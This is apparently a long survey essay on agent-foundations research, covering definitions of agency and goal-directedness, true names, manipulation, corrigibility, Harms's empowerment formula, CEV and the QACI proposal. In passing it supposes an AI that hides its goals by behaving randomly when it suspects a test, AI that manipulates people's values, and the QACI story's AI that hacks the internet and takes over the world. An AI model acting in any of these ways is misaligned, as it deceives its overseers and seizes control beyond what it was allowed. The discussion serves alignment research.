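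The definition has helped expose a mistake in an earlier analysis, which concluded that a recommendation system would have no incentive to change its users' opinions if it maximized clicks predicted by a model of each user. Kenton and colleagues point out that such a model is usually built from data on past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the system's choices. By their definition, the system could therefore be influencing people in a goal-directed way, which the diagram in the earlier analysis didn't show.

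They also prove that their procedure finds the correct agents and goals under five assumptions. Two of these are that every agent chooses its best option whatever change the experimenters make, and that the experimenters can make any change they need in a way the agents can respond to. The theorem is a step toward Wentworth's acid test, but these assumptions exclude the hardest case, an AI that wants to hide a goal and could do so by refusing to adapt whenever it suspected an experiment.

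In borderline cases, whether something counts as an agent depends on what we include in the system. An ordinary thermostat isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if the heater started to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Likewise, Kenton and colleagues say that the process of reinforcement learning is generally an agent but that the policy it produces is not, since the policy is fixed after training. This is a strange result for anyone worried about deployed AI, though it may matter less for language models. A model with fixed weights can still change its plans when told that circumstances have changed, and Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because they can do this.

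### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Two of the same researchers later worked on a definition that gives a degree instead of a yes or no. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the earlier procedure's answer for the same system depends on whether the modeler draws the rules as separate variables. The procedure finds an agent in one diagram of a mouse and none in an equivalent diagram. Their measure follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought people are justified in attributing goals to a system to the extent that this helps predict its behavior.

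Suppose a system might be pursuing a utility function *U*. For each level of competence, they take the policy that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. In a one-step problem, this policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β is 0 for pure chance, infinite for perfect play and negative for a system that does worse than chance. They then ask how much better the best-fitting of these policies, π_β, predicts the system's actual behavior than a uniformly random guess would. For a system that chooses among *n* actions,

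MEG = max over β of E[ log π_β(action | situation) − log(1/*n*) ].

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) adds up the terms for each decision when there are several in a row. For example, a mouse might see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and go toward it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy gives an average log-probability of −0.50 and a random guess gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. In this example, MEG equals the mutual information between the cheese's position and the mouse's move, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that multiplying by a sign would fix this weakness.

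They prove several desirable properties. Changing the zero or unit of the utilities does not change the score, random behavior scores zero, and no system can be goal-directed toward something it cannot affect. They also prove that if a system's actions can affect a distant target only through some earlier set of variables, the system is at least as goal-directed toward those variables as toward the target. So a system with goals for next week must also show goals for tomorrow, and testers do not always have to wait for the final result. Wentworth has this sort of relation in mind, because it connects the definition to a property that people care about for separate reasons.

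The experiments are small, using a simulated grid of 40 squares where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown over a cliff. As the researchers made the agent's behavior more random, its score for the official goal fell from 2.4 to almost zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score of the best policy fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because doing well had become easier and was therefore weaker evidence that the agent was trying. When the procedure could instead search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between about 32 and 35, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and the procedure had picked up this narrower aim.

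None of these tests involved optimizing against the measure, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses that an optimizer could exploit. If testers leave out the variable that a system is actually pursuing, the score may be far too low. If they include the system's own actions as possible goals, any policy that never acts at random can get the maximum score, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward its own text is of little use. The score also describes behavior only in the situations tested. For example, a mouse that moved at random whenever it noticed a test would score zero, even if it pursued cheese with determination the rest of the time.

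### Does agency depend on how one looks?

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) examines whether a machine's internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs about a hidden environment, held by something that is choosing good actions in it. Unlike in *Discovering Agents*, how the machine came to exist doesn't matter. Even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which its internal states influence an environment. By MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the same machine has no goal-directedness toward anything outside itself, because it can't affect anything there.

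These researchers started from different instances of agency and arrived at different formulations, which is a warning sign under Wentworth's first test. One response is that agency can be defined only relative to a frame of reference, as Abel and colleagues argued in 2025. The cases above give this some support, since whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether the system includes its designers, and a MEG score depends on which variables the testers choose.

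A definition of agency that depends on a frame of reference could still be a true name. Velocity depends on a frame too, but physicists have exact rules for converting it from one frame to another, and they agree on which quantities stay the same. Theories of agency don't yet have comparable rules. Without them, a developer who wants to show that a system has no dangerous goals can choose a frame in which it has none, perhaps without realizing it.

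A principled way to draw boundaries between the parts of a system would help. This is largely the question of modularity, which Wentworth had used as an example of a concept with no good definition. The July 2022 post *What Is The True Name of Modularity?* looked for one, explicitly using his terms.

### Can theorists manage without experiments?

Altair's post *Agent foundations* (2025) explains why people who look for these definitions seldom run experiments. Altair thinks that people already have enough information about agents from ordinary life and lack only an understanding of it. Altair also says the work isn't quite mathematics, because it is about something real, while a mathematician can study any consistent set of axioms. It isn't quite science either, because scientists usually look for the laws behind something already observed, and the most powerful agents don't exist yet. Researchers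 are still working out which mathematical objects describe them.

Computer science is the model for this. Once researchers had a good definition of computation, they could prove important results about it without checking each one on a machine, and they worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer. Altair also suggested that Alan Turing developed his theory to build better computers. A commenter replied that Turing's 1936 paper was meant to solve a problem in pure mathematics, and Altair admitted that he wasn't very confident about the history.

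The commenter who wrote the longest reply to the post thought this approach had little chance of working. They argued that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the much larger amount that never did. Computation may be unusual in having such a neat definition, so it is a poor guide to whether agency has one. The commenter also asked why a theory of agents should not apply to humans or existing AI models, which are at least partly agentic and easy to study. If the theory describes neither, there is little reason to trust it for the first very powerful AI.

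Another commenter answered that Galileo, Einstein and Turing had all made progress by thinking before anyone ran the relevant experiment. The critic agreed that thought experiments are useful but said that physicists had then tested the resulting theories and discarded many. Altair conceded part of this, and worries constantly about whether a theorem's assumptions match reality. Altair intends to look for concrete applications as soon as a theory makes strong claims, but after a little over three years of work there was not yet such a theory to check.

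This is a reasonable defense of working on theory first, since an experiment can't test a definition that nobody has written down. The defense is weaker for definitions that already exist. Wentworth asks for experiments as well as proofs in his acid test, and MacDermott and colleagues have a formula that can be computed, at least for small systems. They hope to apply it to a neural network's internal states as well as its behavior. A demanding test would be to train a network to pursue a known goal while keeping its score on their measure as low as possible, then check whether the measure still detects the goal.

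## Do concepts such as manipulation and corrigibility have exact definitions at all?

No proposed definition of optimization or agency has clearly passed Wentworth's tests. Researchers may just need more time, but some concepts that alignment relies on may have no exact definition. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised this doubt before Wentworth made his argument, asking in 2018 whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness.

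### Momentum or fitness?

Physicists can define momentum in a short equation and prove things about it. Biologists rely on fitness just as heavily, but nobody can write a simple formula for an organism's fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo used the term "realism about rationality" for the view that intelligence is like momentum and can be described by a simple, powerful theory. He was skeptical, partly because intelligence looks messy wherever people can examine it, including in humans, animals and neural networks.

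One reply was that fitness can be described mathematically. It is roughly an organism's expected number of descendants, and biologists have good equations for how selection acts on it. Only the particular organisms are complicated. In the same way, there could be a fairly simple theory of which coastlines are possible, even though nobody expects a simple formula for the coastline of Africa. A theory of intelligence would describe the whole range of possible minds, and the messiness of human minds would be a detail. Someone else in the discussion found this too hopeful and gave the example of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices. The ordinary method takes about *n*³ steps. Faster methods take about *n*^2.8 or *n*^2.4 steps, but each is more complicated than the last. If better ways of thinking are also more complicated, the most capable minds may be the hardest to describe.

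Abram Demski, one of the two researchers behind *Embedded Agency*, thought that rationality was probably closer to fitness but that this didn't matter much. Biologists needed a theory of evolution anyway, and they have built further theories on fitness, such as kin selection. His main critic answered that people can build many layers on a theory only if it is extremely precise. A programmer who adds two numbers can ignore the computer's circuits because they practically never fail. A less precise theory supports conclusions only about things close to it. Evolution, for example, explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective. The critic thought that real AI systems were at least two layers away from any theory of rationality. Demski thought that an argument for safety doesn't need precise predictions, as long as it depends on only a few assumptions and each is very likely to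 be true.

Ngo later restated his doubt, suggesting that a concept can work well in ordinary cases but stop making sense at the extreme. For example, one organism can be fitter than another, but it is hard to say what a perfectly fit organism would be. This version of the doubt bears more directly on true names, which have to work in the extreme cases that strong optimization leads to.

### Is the world messy, or only people's maps of it?

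Wentworth had a similar argument with Charlie Steiner, who commented on his 2022 post. Steiner thought human values are messy and any pointer to them will be too. He regards some of his own intuitions as his real values and others as biases, but he draws this line in a very messy way.

Wentworth replied that the messiness probably came from Steiner's understanding of the concepts rather than from the concepts themselves, because any concept looks messy to people who haven't yet found its true name. He suspected that before the mid-20th century most people would have called markets and reputations inherently messy, yet both now have clean mathematical descriptions. As an undergraduate working in systems biology, he had told his adviser that some of their research goals were unrealistic because biology was too messy, and he now thinks he was completely wrong.

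He said that if many clever people with strong incentives looked for a clean formulation and failed, that would suggest the subject itself is messy. But he thinks there is little evidence of this kind so far, because few people have the skill to find true names and it is hard to tell who does. When subjects that everyone considered hopelessly messy keep turning out to have simple structure, he counts that as evidence against messiness. His optimism came from seeing this in biology.

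Steiner wasn't persuaded by the biology because, even if people can explain everything a cell does, the full explanation is very complicated compared with anything in physics and generalizes only to organisms that work in much the same way. Steiner then described three hypotheses about a string of a billion bits that can be compressed to a hundred million. On the "true name" hypothesis, a few neat patterns explain most of the data and the rest is noise. On the "fractal" hypothesis, a few simple patterns explain some of the data, a larger number of less simple ones explain more, and so on. On the "total mess" hypothesis, most of the compression comes from big, tangled programs whose output would change completely if someone flipped a few bits.

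Wentworth accepted the image but added that a string nobody can compress any further is itself random. In his view, whatever isn't simple structure can be treated as noise, which is simple in its own way. His earlier example was a hurricane whose course could be altered by any butterfly in the world. A forecaster who knows about a million of the butterflies learns almost nothing about the hurricane's course, so it is best to treat them all as chance. He admitted that this part of his argument was more debatable than the rest.

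It does seem to be the weakest part. A random encryption key can't be compressed either, but nobody can read the message without it. So the incompressible part of a description can matter a great deal, as it would under the "total mess" hypothesis. Another commenter noticed a similar problem with the butterflies. Their effects swamp one another because nothing coordinates them, whereas an optimizer can make many small effects add up.

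Wentworth's general claim is also hard to test. One reader pointed out that theories of gravity and electromagnetism have repeatedly turned out to be too simple. Wentworth can reply that the early theories used the wrong concepts, but he could say this about any failure. His evidence from biology and markets gives some reason to keep looking for clean definitions, but the case has to be made for each concept separately.

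### Manipulation and free will

Manipulation is harder to define than optimization because it involves one agent's influence on what another agent wants. Corrigibility depends on the concept of manipulation, because an AI that leaves its off switch alone but talks people out of using it has not really accepted correction. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, points out that the 2015 paper *Corrigibility* already required that an AI not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.

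In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes guesses that manipulation, corrigibility and empowerment have no true names, or at least none that would help in practice. He had hoped to find one for his work on designs for AI with motives loosely modeled on human kindness. An AI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, so he would also have it respect people's preferences and norms. But he worries that the AI would then gradually shift those norms until they allowed the heroin. A robust definition of manipulation might prevent this.

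Byrnes starts from how people intuitively understand one another. Someone who watches a friend reach for a cup of coffee can't predict each movement but can predict that the friend will drink. Byrnes argues that people treat this unpredictability as part of what the friend is, and imagine a self whose wants have no causes. They then judge actions by tracing them back to the free will where they seem to begin. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, the action seems to begin with Bob, so Bob has manipulated Ahmed. Empowering people, on this view, means letting more of what happens begin with them. People also tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't.

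People's wants have causes, such as hormones, upbringing and conversations. So the better someone can predict a person, the less sense it makes to ask whether a choice was that person's own. People who balance a pile of rocks don't wonder whether they are letting the rocks express themselves, and Byrnes expects very capable AI to see humans in much the same way. A rule against manipulation that depends on the idea of uncaused free will would then no longer constrain the AI's plans.

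Humans share this confused idea and still manage to help each other, but that may not answer Byrnes, because an AI that became good at predicting people might set aside the way of thinking that contains the concept of manipulation. People at NASA similarly set aside the intuition that the Moon follows them when they walk home at night, and use physics to plot a course to it. Byrnes adds that humans who learn how to change other people's desires mostly do so, and call it inspiration or leadership.

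Byrnes's argument depends less on the claim about free will than it seems to. One commenter described manipulation without mentioning free will, as spreading falsehoods or half-truths that predictably give someone wrong beliefs, so that they act in a way that serves the manipulator. This covers Bob and the button, but not the case that worries Byrnes most, in which an AI changes what people want by telling them true things. Byrnes answered that he had discussed free will mainly to show that an exact definition might not exist. Nobody doubts that socks are real, even without a mathematical definition of a sock, but he thinks people shouldn't assume the same of manipulation. The main support for his conclusion is that no definition he could find or think of does what he needs.

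### Formal attempts to separate counsel from manipulation

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) studies corrigibility in the off-switch game, a simple model in which an AI can either act or let a human decide whether to turn it off. The AI has five goals, in strict order of priority: defer to the human, keep the switch working, tell the truth, have little impact on the world and do its task. Nayebi proves that this AI is corrigible in the game, including in versions where the players see only part of the situation. The proof is about shutdown and doesn't settle what manipulation is. An AI that never lies can still choose which truths to tell, and a limit on impact applies to good and bad influence alike.

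Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose that an AI's overriding goal should be to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it. This requires some idea of what it means to empower someone. Harms had tried to define it in 2024. In his definition, people have power to the extent that acting on their values leads to better results, by those values, than acting on other values would. If *v* and *v*′ are two sets of values drawn independently from a fixed distribution, then

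power = average of [ *v*(result if the action expresses *v*) − *v*(result if the action expresses *v*′) ].

In both terms, the person's actual values are assumed to be *v*′. This stops an AI from scoring well by reading people's minds and ignoring what they do.

Harms's example is Queen Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favorite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her servants bring the right dish 70% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other two at random, her meals are worth 44.5 to her on average. If her orders were based on random tastes, the average would be 13.3. Her power is the difference, about 31. With perfectly obedient servants, it would be about 57. If the servants instead read her face and always bring her favorite, pizza, whatever she orders, her power is zero.

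An AI could also increase people's power by changing their values, so Harms multiplied the gain in power by a second factor, which measures how similar people's values are to a baseline, the values they would have had if the AI had done nothing. This factor penalizes both manipulation and counsel. Harms acknowledged that it would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy, and said he had no better formula. A reader noticed that the AI couldn't protect people from manipulation by others either, because this would also make their values differ from the baseline. Harms agreed, and suggested comparing people's values with what they would be if the AI did nothing for only a moment.

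Byrnes thought that Harms had understated how bad this stopgap was, since plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that he meant people's basic values, not the plans that follow from them. An AI could change his plan to go to a store by telling him it was closed, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him harrowing stories about their suffering. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated the problem, but said he still had no idea how to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI he studies. Harms's distinction does allow a lot of ordinary advice. But some people would want to hear the truth about pigs even if it changed their values, and his rule doesn't separate changes a person would welcome from those they wouldn't.

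The formula for power had a worse flaw, which Harms found about a year after publishing it. Suppose Alice is equally likely to prefer pizza or cake, and gets 1 from the dish she prefers, −1 from the other and −100 from poison. An AI that always brings what she orders scores 1 on average. Now suppose the AI brings her order when it doesn't match her real taste and poison when it does. If *v* and *v*′ are the same, the two terms of the formula cancel and the score is zero. If they differ, the first term is 1 and the second is −100, so the score is 101. The average is 50.5, compared with 1 for obedience. But Alice usually orders what she likes, so this AI would usually bring her poison.

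Removing the second term would prevent this, but an AI given unclear instructions might then gather power until it knew what to do with it. Harms advised people to discard the formula except as a cautionary tale, though he still thinks corrigibility is a promising goal. The formula looked reasonable and gave sensible answers in simple examples, and Harms said that none of the researchers who read it seemed to notice the problem. Its failure doesn't show that no correct formula exists.

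Byrnes thinks the other proposals he considers have the same problem, though they don't use this formula. Demski's "Vingean agency" counts something as an agent if an observer can predict the results it will achieve but not the actions it will take. This depends partly on the observer, as Yudkowsky's account of optimization does. Byrnes objects instead that if an AI brainwashed people into wanting paperclips and they then made clever plans to produce them, the definition would still count them as agents. It applies to how people pursue their desires, and brainwashing changes the desires themselves.

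Demski replied with a different idea, which he calls legitimacy. A change of mind is legitimate if the person would have trusted it beforehand. People usually trust their future opinions more than their present ones, because they expect to have learned something by then, but they make exceptions for opinions they might form while drunk or deceived. This explains why someone might refuse heroin while knowing that they would enjoy it and want more. Byrnes found the word helpful but didn't think it was a true name, because Demski expects a full account of which changes are legitimate to be as complex as human values.

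Another approach is to let an AI inform people as long as it doesn't try to steer what they end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this fits people's intuitions well but objects that it rules out too much counsel. He wants AI to discover important and surprising things, especially about AI safety, and to explain them properly. To do this, it has to care whether people understand, notice where they are confused and look for better explanations. Because beliefs and desires are closely connected, an AI that did this would also be steering what people want.

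One commenter suggested that an AI could try to help people fully understand the evidence, without aiming for any particular conclusion. This looks like the best of the suggestions, because good teachers do something similar. This approach still needs a definition of full understanding that an AI couldn't exploit, and an AI would have some influence over people's conclusions by choosing which evidence to explain.

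Impact measures, which penalize an AI for large effects on the world, are less promising. A true and important fact can change someone's life as much as brainwashing can, so the size of an effect is little help in telling counsel from manipulation. Byrnes also rejects attainable utility preservation, which limits how much an AI changes what agents can achieve. He thinks it relies on the same picture of agents who freely choose what to do.

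Another commenter described a proposal from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. An AI would consider all its possible actions and the future versions of a person that each could produce. It would take an action only if those versions, taken together, approved of it. Suppose it could show someone an advertisement so persuasive that they would want a world full of paperclips. The version who saw the advertisement would approve, but nearly all the others would be horrified, so the AI wouldn't show it. The proposal doesn't rely on free will, but it needs a rule for how much weight each future version gets. The commenter also suspected that the proposal would give terrible results for extremely intelligent AI.

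Byrnes's survey shows that nobody has a definition he could use, but it is weaker evidence that no definition exists. By Wentworth's standard, failure counts for much only after many capable people have tried, and few have worked on this problem. Byrnes also sets some ideas aside because he doesn't know how to give his kind of AI such an abstract goal. One of these ideas is that manipulation might mean pushing people away from what they would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. He has doubts about whether that is well defined, but his main complaint is that he can't build an AI with that goal. This is a good reason for him to look elsewhere, but not to think that manipulation has no exact definition.

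### Would any intelligent system need a concept of non-manipulation?

Wentworth replies to Byrnes with an indirect argument that a definition exists. He thinks general intelligence works by breaking problems into smaller ones and passing each to another copy of the same problem-solver. A copy working on one subproblem might do better by taking over the copies working on others. If this happened constantly, the system could never finish a complicated plan. So any general intelligence built this way must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other. Wentworth guesses that there is one natural way to do this, which would be the true name of corrigibility. He admits the argument is frustrating because it gives almost no indication of what the definition would be.

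Byrnes answered with the example of a wet sweater that he wants to wear in ten minutes to look nice. A very hot dryer would dry it in time but also shrink it. He says he avoids the hot dryer because he cares about looking nice all along, and drying the sweater matters only for that purpose. He compares this to looking at a large painting, where a person focuses on one patch at a time but keeps the rest in mind. He doesn't think it involves one part of his mind respecting another. The lesson for AI would be to keep the supervisor's wishes in mind at all times, which he already regards as the obvious plan.

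Wentworth thought this overestimated people. They often get absorbed in a subgoal and forget why they wanted it, so they focus on drying the sweater and lose sight of looking nice. Byrnes agreed that this happens but said people notice the failure afterwards and learn from it. Another commenter argued that the puzzle remains even if a mind does one thing at a time. People who need to buy food may tie a string around a finger to remind themselves, but they don't seriously consider making themselves vomit so they will be hungrier and buy more. Something makes them willing to influence their future selves in one way and not the other.

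This supports Wentworth's premise that minds have some protection of this kind. His argument works only if the protection is also a single concept, not a collection of habits and rough checks, and if that concept applies to people. The second condition is harder to meet. A subproblem-solver has a definite task, so it is fairly clear when something has interfered with it. Byrnes's problem arises because people's goals are not definite in this way, and people want help working out what their goals should be.

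The parts of a mind might also avoid manipulating each other simply because manipulation isn't among their options. One commenter suggested that a planner working out a route to the store may be able to choose actions such as turning left at the light, but not brainwashing the rest of the mind into wanting only to go to the store. Such a planner would need no concept of manipulation. Developers could build some AI tools this way, but it would be hard to do for an AI that gives people advice, because whatever it tells them can change what they want.

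## Can human values be defined exactly enough to optimize?

Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* suggests two targets besides corrigibility: human values themselves, if they have a true name, and a pointer to those values.

Anyone who tries to write human values down directly is likely to leave something out. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) criticized people who wanted to give AI ten commandments or four great moral principles. He imagined that human psychology was a sum of 245 components and that someone copied the first ten into an AI, with some errors. He worried less about the errors than about the other 235 components, which the AI would ignore. For example, it might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. This fits the later theorem that an optimizer drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. A pointer to human values is attractive because it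 doesn't require anyone to list them all.

### A market as a pointer to valuable nails

Wentworth's example of a pointer is a competitive market with a way to track sellers' reputations. Buyers judge whether the goods are good, and the market gives sellers a reason to care about that judgment. Suppose a nail factory earns 1 a month by selling good nails. It could make 5 at once by selling a bad batch, but then nobody would buy from it again. If it has a 1% chance each month of closing for some other reason, its honest business is worth about 100 in total, so cheating would lose money. If the owners know that they will close next month, cheating earns them more.

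Charlie Steiner replied that a nail factory's revenue tracks the quality of its nails only under conditions close to today's. The link would break if the owner became too smart, the economy too irrational or technology too advanced. He was sure that an equally neat pointer to human values existed, but expected it to fail in the same conditions. Wentworth answered that his pointer was the market and the reputations together, not revenue, and that economists know when it will break because they have a robust mathematical theory of efficient markets. One known case is an owner clever enough to get around the market.

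Knowing a pointer's limits in advance is useful, but these limits are a problem for alignment. A powerful AI running the factory would be able to get around the market, perhaps by persuading buyers that they want thumbtacks. So the nail market seems to be a true name only when sellers are not much cleverer than their customers. Nails are also a fairly easy case, because customers can test whether a nail holds. People are often unsure what they value, and a pointer to values would have to draw on their judgment without giving the AI a chance to corrupt it.

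### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to humanity as the wishes people would share "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.

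The part about the people we wish we were deals with conflicting desires. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. An AI that can read Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

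He suggested three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Distance is mainly how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. All three weaken a wish, and they weaken requests for action faster than warnings. Suppose people's unimaginably distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody can understand now. The AI shouldn't press cheesecake on people, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecake they have. If humanity's volition proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt would have to fail visibly and safely.

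None of this is a mathematical definition. Yudkowsky called the three measures ad hoc, and described the procedure for getting from a brain to a volition as "something complicated". He came to think of CEV as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure just good enough for asking people what they would like to replace it with. This makes the programmers' task easier, because they don't have to get everything right the first time. But he accepted that the first procedure must be well defined in an engineering sense. He also thought that different satisfactory starting procedures might lead to different final ones.

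### QACI, a goal made only of mathematics

Orthogonal, a small research organization founded by Tamsin Leake (who writes online as carado), tried to supply the missing mathematics. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023) argued that an AI's goal should contain no human words for the AI to interpret, because the AI's concepts will change as it learns. The goal should also be "eventually aligned", meaning that it works above some level of capability instead of only below one. Leake's standard is that an imaginary oracle with unlimited computing power would act well if given the goal.

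A goal can be exact even if nobody can compute it. "The 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi" picks out one digit, although nobody knows which. *The formal goal is a pointer* answers the objection that Orthogonal's goal is uncomputable in a similar way. It argues that a very capable AI will learn what people value anyway, as part of its model of the world, so the goal only has to single those values out. Once the AI sees that a huge formula is equivalent to human values, it doesn't need to compute it.

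Orthogonal's candidate is the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, which *the QACI alignment plan* describes as a possible implementation of CEV. Leake explains it with a story about a user called Cindy:

1. A program generates a gigabyte of random data, called the question, and stores it on Cindy's computer. Data this long will practically never occur twice by chance, so it marks one time and place in the universe.
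2. Cindy has a limited interval in which to produce another piece of data, called the answer.
3. She then starts an AI whose goal refers to a hypothetical world. In that world, the random data is replaced by the text "what should the utility function be?"
4. The hypothetical Cindy reads this and starts work. She won't finish in one interval, so her answer can be a formula that refers to another hypothetical interval, in which another Cindy receives her notes.
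5. The chain continues until one of the Cindys returns a finished utility function. The AI never has to run the chain, but it acts on its best guess about what the result would be.

Leake and Persson turned this story into set theory in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. Their formula ranges over every universe that a universal quantum computer could simulate. It locates the question in a universe using pairs of programs. One program splits a state of the world into the question and everything else, and the other puts the world back together with a different text in the question's place. Pairs get more weight if they are simple and fast, and if the altered world shares more of its past with the original. The answer must carry a signature of about 268 megabytes, computed from the answer and the question together, presumably to keep stray data from being counted as a reply.

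Each hypothesis *h* about the universe and the location of the data leads to a function *u*ₕ that scores the AI's possible actions. (An earlier version scored whole worlds.) Leake and Persson had not settled how to combine these functions, but the simplest option is an average weighted by *w*(*h*), the weight of each hypothesis:

score(*a*) = Σ *w*(*h*) × *u*ₕ(*a*).

This is far more exact than CEV, but wrong hypotheses can still make the formula choose the wrong action. Suppose Cindy's true answer gives two actions scores of 0.9 and 0.7, while answers from wrong locations give the same actions 0 and 1. The formula then prefers the first action only if the true answer has more than 83% of the weight. In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, Leake expected the programs to return "garbage" nearly all the time when applied to other worlds, and hoped that the real answers would stand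 out from it. That is plausible for random garbage, which favors no particular action, but not for deliberate fakes. One critic imagined aliens elsewhere who stage the scene to supply their own answer. Leake was not confident that the scheme would prevent this.

Things could also go wrong inside the chain. A truck might hit one of the hypothetical Cindys, or she might spill coffee on her keyboard. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of such an accident, a chain of a million steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding them all. Leake suggested putting slightly different versions of each question to a thousand Cindys and ignoring garbled replies. This should protect against independent accidents, but it would do little if somebody in the hypothetical world built a misaligned AI that took over the answers, or if a strange idea spread from one Cindy to the next. Leake had no solution to the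 spread of strange ideas but thought it unlikely enough for the plan to remain promising.

The real AI also has to act before it knows what the chain would return. In Leake's story, it "very carefully" hacks the internet and takes over the world to get more computing power. Leake hoped it would be careful because it could guess that its user dislikes damage. One critic thought anyone who could make an AI this careful would already have solved alignment. Another pointed out that nobody knows how to build an AI that pursues a chosen formula, and thought this was the harder problem. A more sympathetic reader accepted that nobody knows how to do this, but said a formula that really would lead to a good future would be progress because it would give researchers a new set of true names to aim for.

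Whether QACI is such a formula depends on the hypothetical world. A critic asked whether the mathematics defined that world properly. Leake replied that it would always define some world, though perhaps not the intended one. So the formula may be precise without being robust, like the number of nails. *The formal goal is a pointer* accepts that if the formula points to the wrong thing, the AI will notice the mistake and maximize that thing anyway. Nobody can rule out such a mistake by computing the formula and looking at the result.

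### Which preferences should settle a conflict between preferences?

Even a perfect pointer to human values would work only if those values were definite. In the comments on Wentworth's post, Steven Byrnes argued that it is easy to point to a person's current preferences, but that an AI can't just optimize them, because they contradict one another, sometimes involve things that don't exist, such as ghosts, and stop making sense in unfamiliar situations. Someone has to say how the AI should resolve these problems, but people can answer that normative question only by consulting their own preferences, which have the same problems.

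The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example of inconsistent preferences. Francene would rather vacation in New York than San Francisco, in San Francisco than Los Angeles, and in Los Angeles than New York. Wherever an AI sends her, she would rather be somewhere else. To rank the cities consistently, the AI has to overrule one of these preferences, but the preferences themselves don't determine which one. If it asks her, she may be just as undecided about how to choose.

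An AI that goes by what Francene wants now therefore inherits the inconsistency. If it goes by how satisfied she is afterwards, it has a reason to brainwash her, since it could send her anywhere and then change her to be delighted. A commenter suggested a compromise in which the AI predicts how the present and future person would each rate every plan, then picks the plan whose lower rating is highest. Suppose an honest plan gets 6 now and 7 later, while obvious brainwashing gets 2 now and 10 later. The AI picks the honest plan. But if the brainwashing is hidden well enough to get 8 from the present person, the AI picks that instead. The commenter had already noticed this weakness and offered the rule only as a rough first draft. Byrnes suspected, without much confidence, that any version with all the holes closed would be messy.

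Another suggestion was that preferences may be messy while the process that produces them is not. Byrnes was optimistic that people would eventually understand this process completely. He still expected them to struggle to specify what an AI should do, because explaining how someone came to want two incompatible things doesn't settle which one to act on.

Carlsmith found similar problems in a popular view in metaethics, which holds that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of that person would value. Someone has to decide which version counts as ideal. One option is a version with full information, but no human brain could hold it all. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself, "Galaxy Joe", with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light that Carlsmith can't understand. Carlsmith is more drawn to a world of happy puppies,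 which Galaxy Joe tells him would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether Galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone wrong.

Full information may also fail to single out one ideal self. The same person might become an egoist if they read a certain novel first, but stay an altruist if they read other things before it. Facts alone don't determine how much weight to give a simple principle when it clashes with an intuition.

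A second option is to follow the person's own views about how they should be idealized, but these can be mistaken, and as conflicted as the person's other preferences. A third is to ask the idealized person, which is circular. Someone whom the procedure had turned into a paperclip maximizer might well believe it had corrected their values. Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem, because each choice in the procedure still needs a justification, such as why ten copies of a person should think for a thousand years rather than a hundred copies for a million.

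Carlsmith allows that many reasonable procedures might converge. If they don't, their results may still overlap a good deal, since few of his possible ideal selves would want to maximize helium or eat as many bricks as possible. He concludes that people can treat their hypothetical selves as advisers, but have to decide for themselves how much authority to give them.

Partial agreement between the procedures is more useful to someone who wants advice than to an optimizer. Their results will agree most about familiar choices, but a strong optimizer looks for the best possible outcome. One ideal self may want that outcome to contain puppies, while another may want patterns of light. Yudkowsky's rule that warnings should count for more than requests helps somewhat, because ideal selves that disagree about the best future may still agree about many futures to avoid.

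### Can a group have values?

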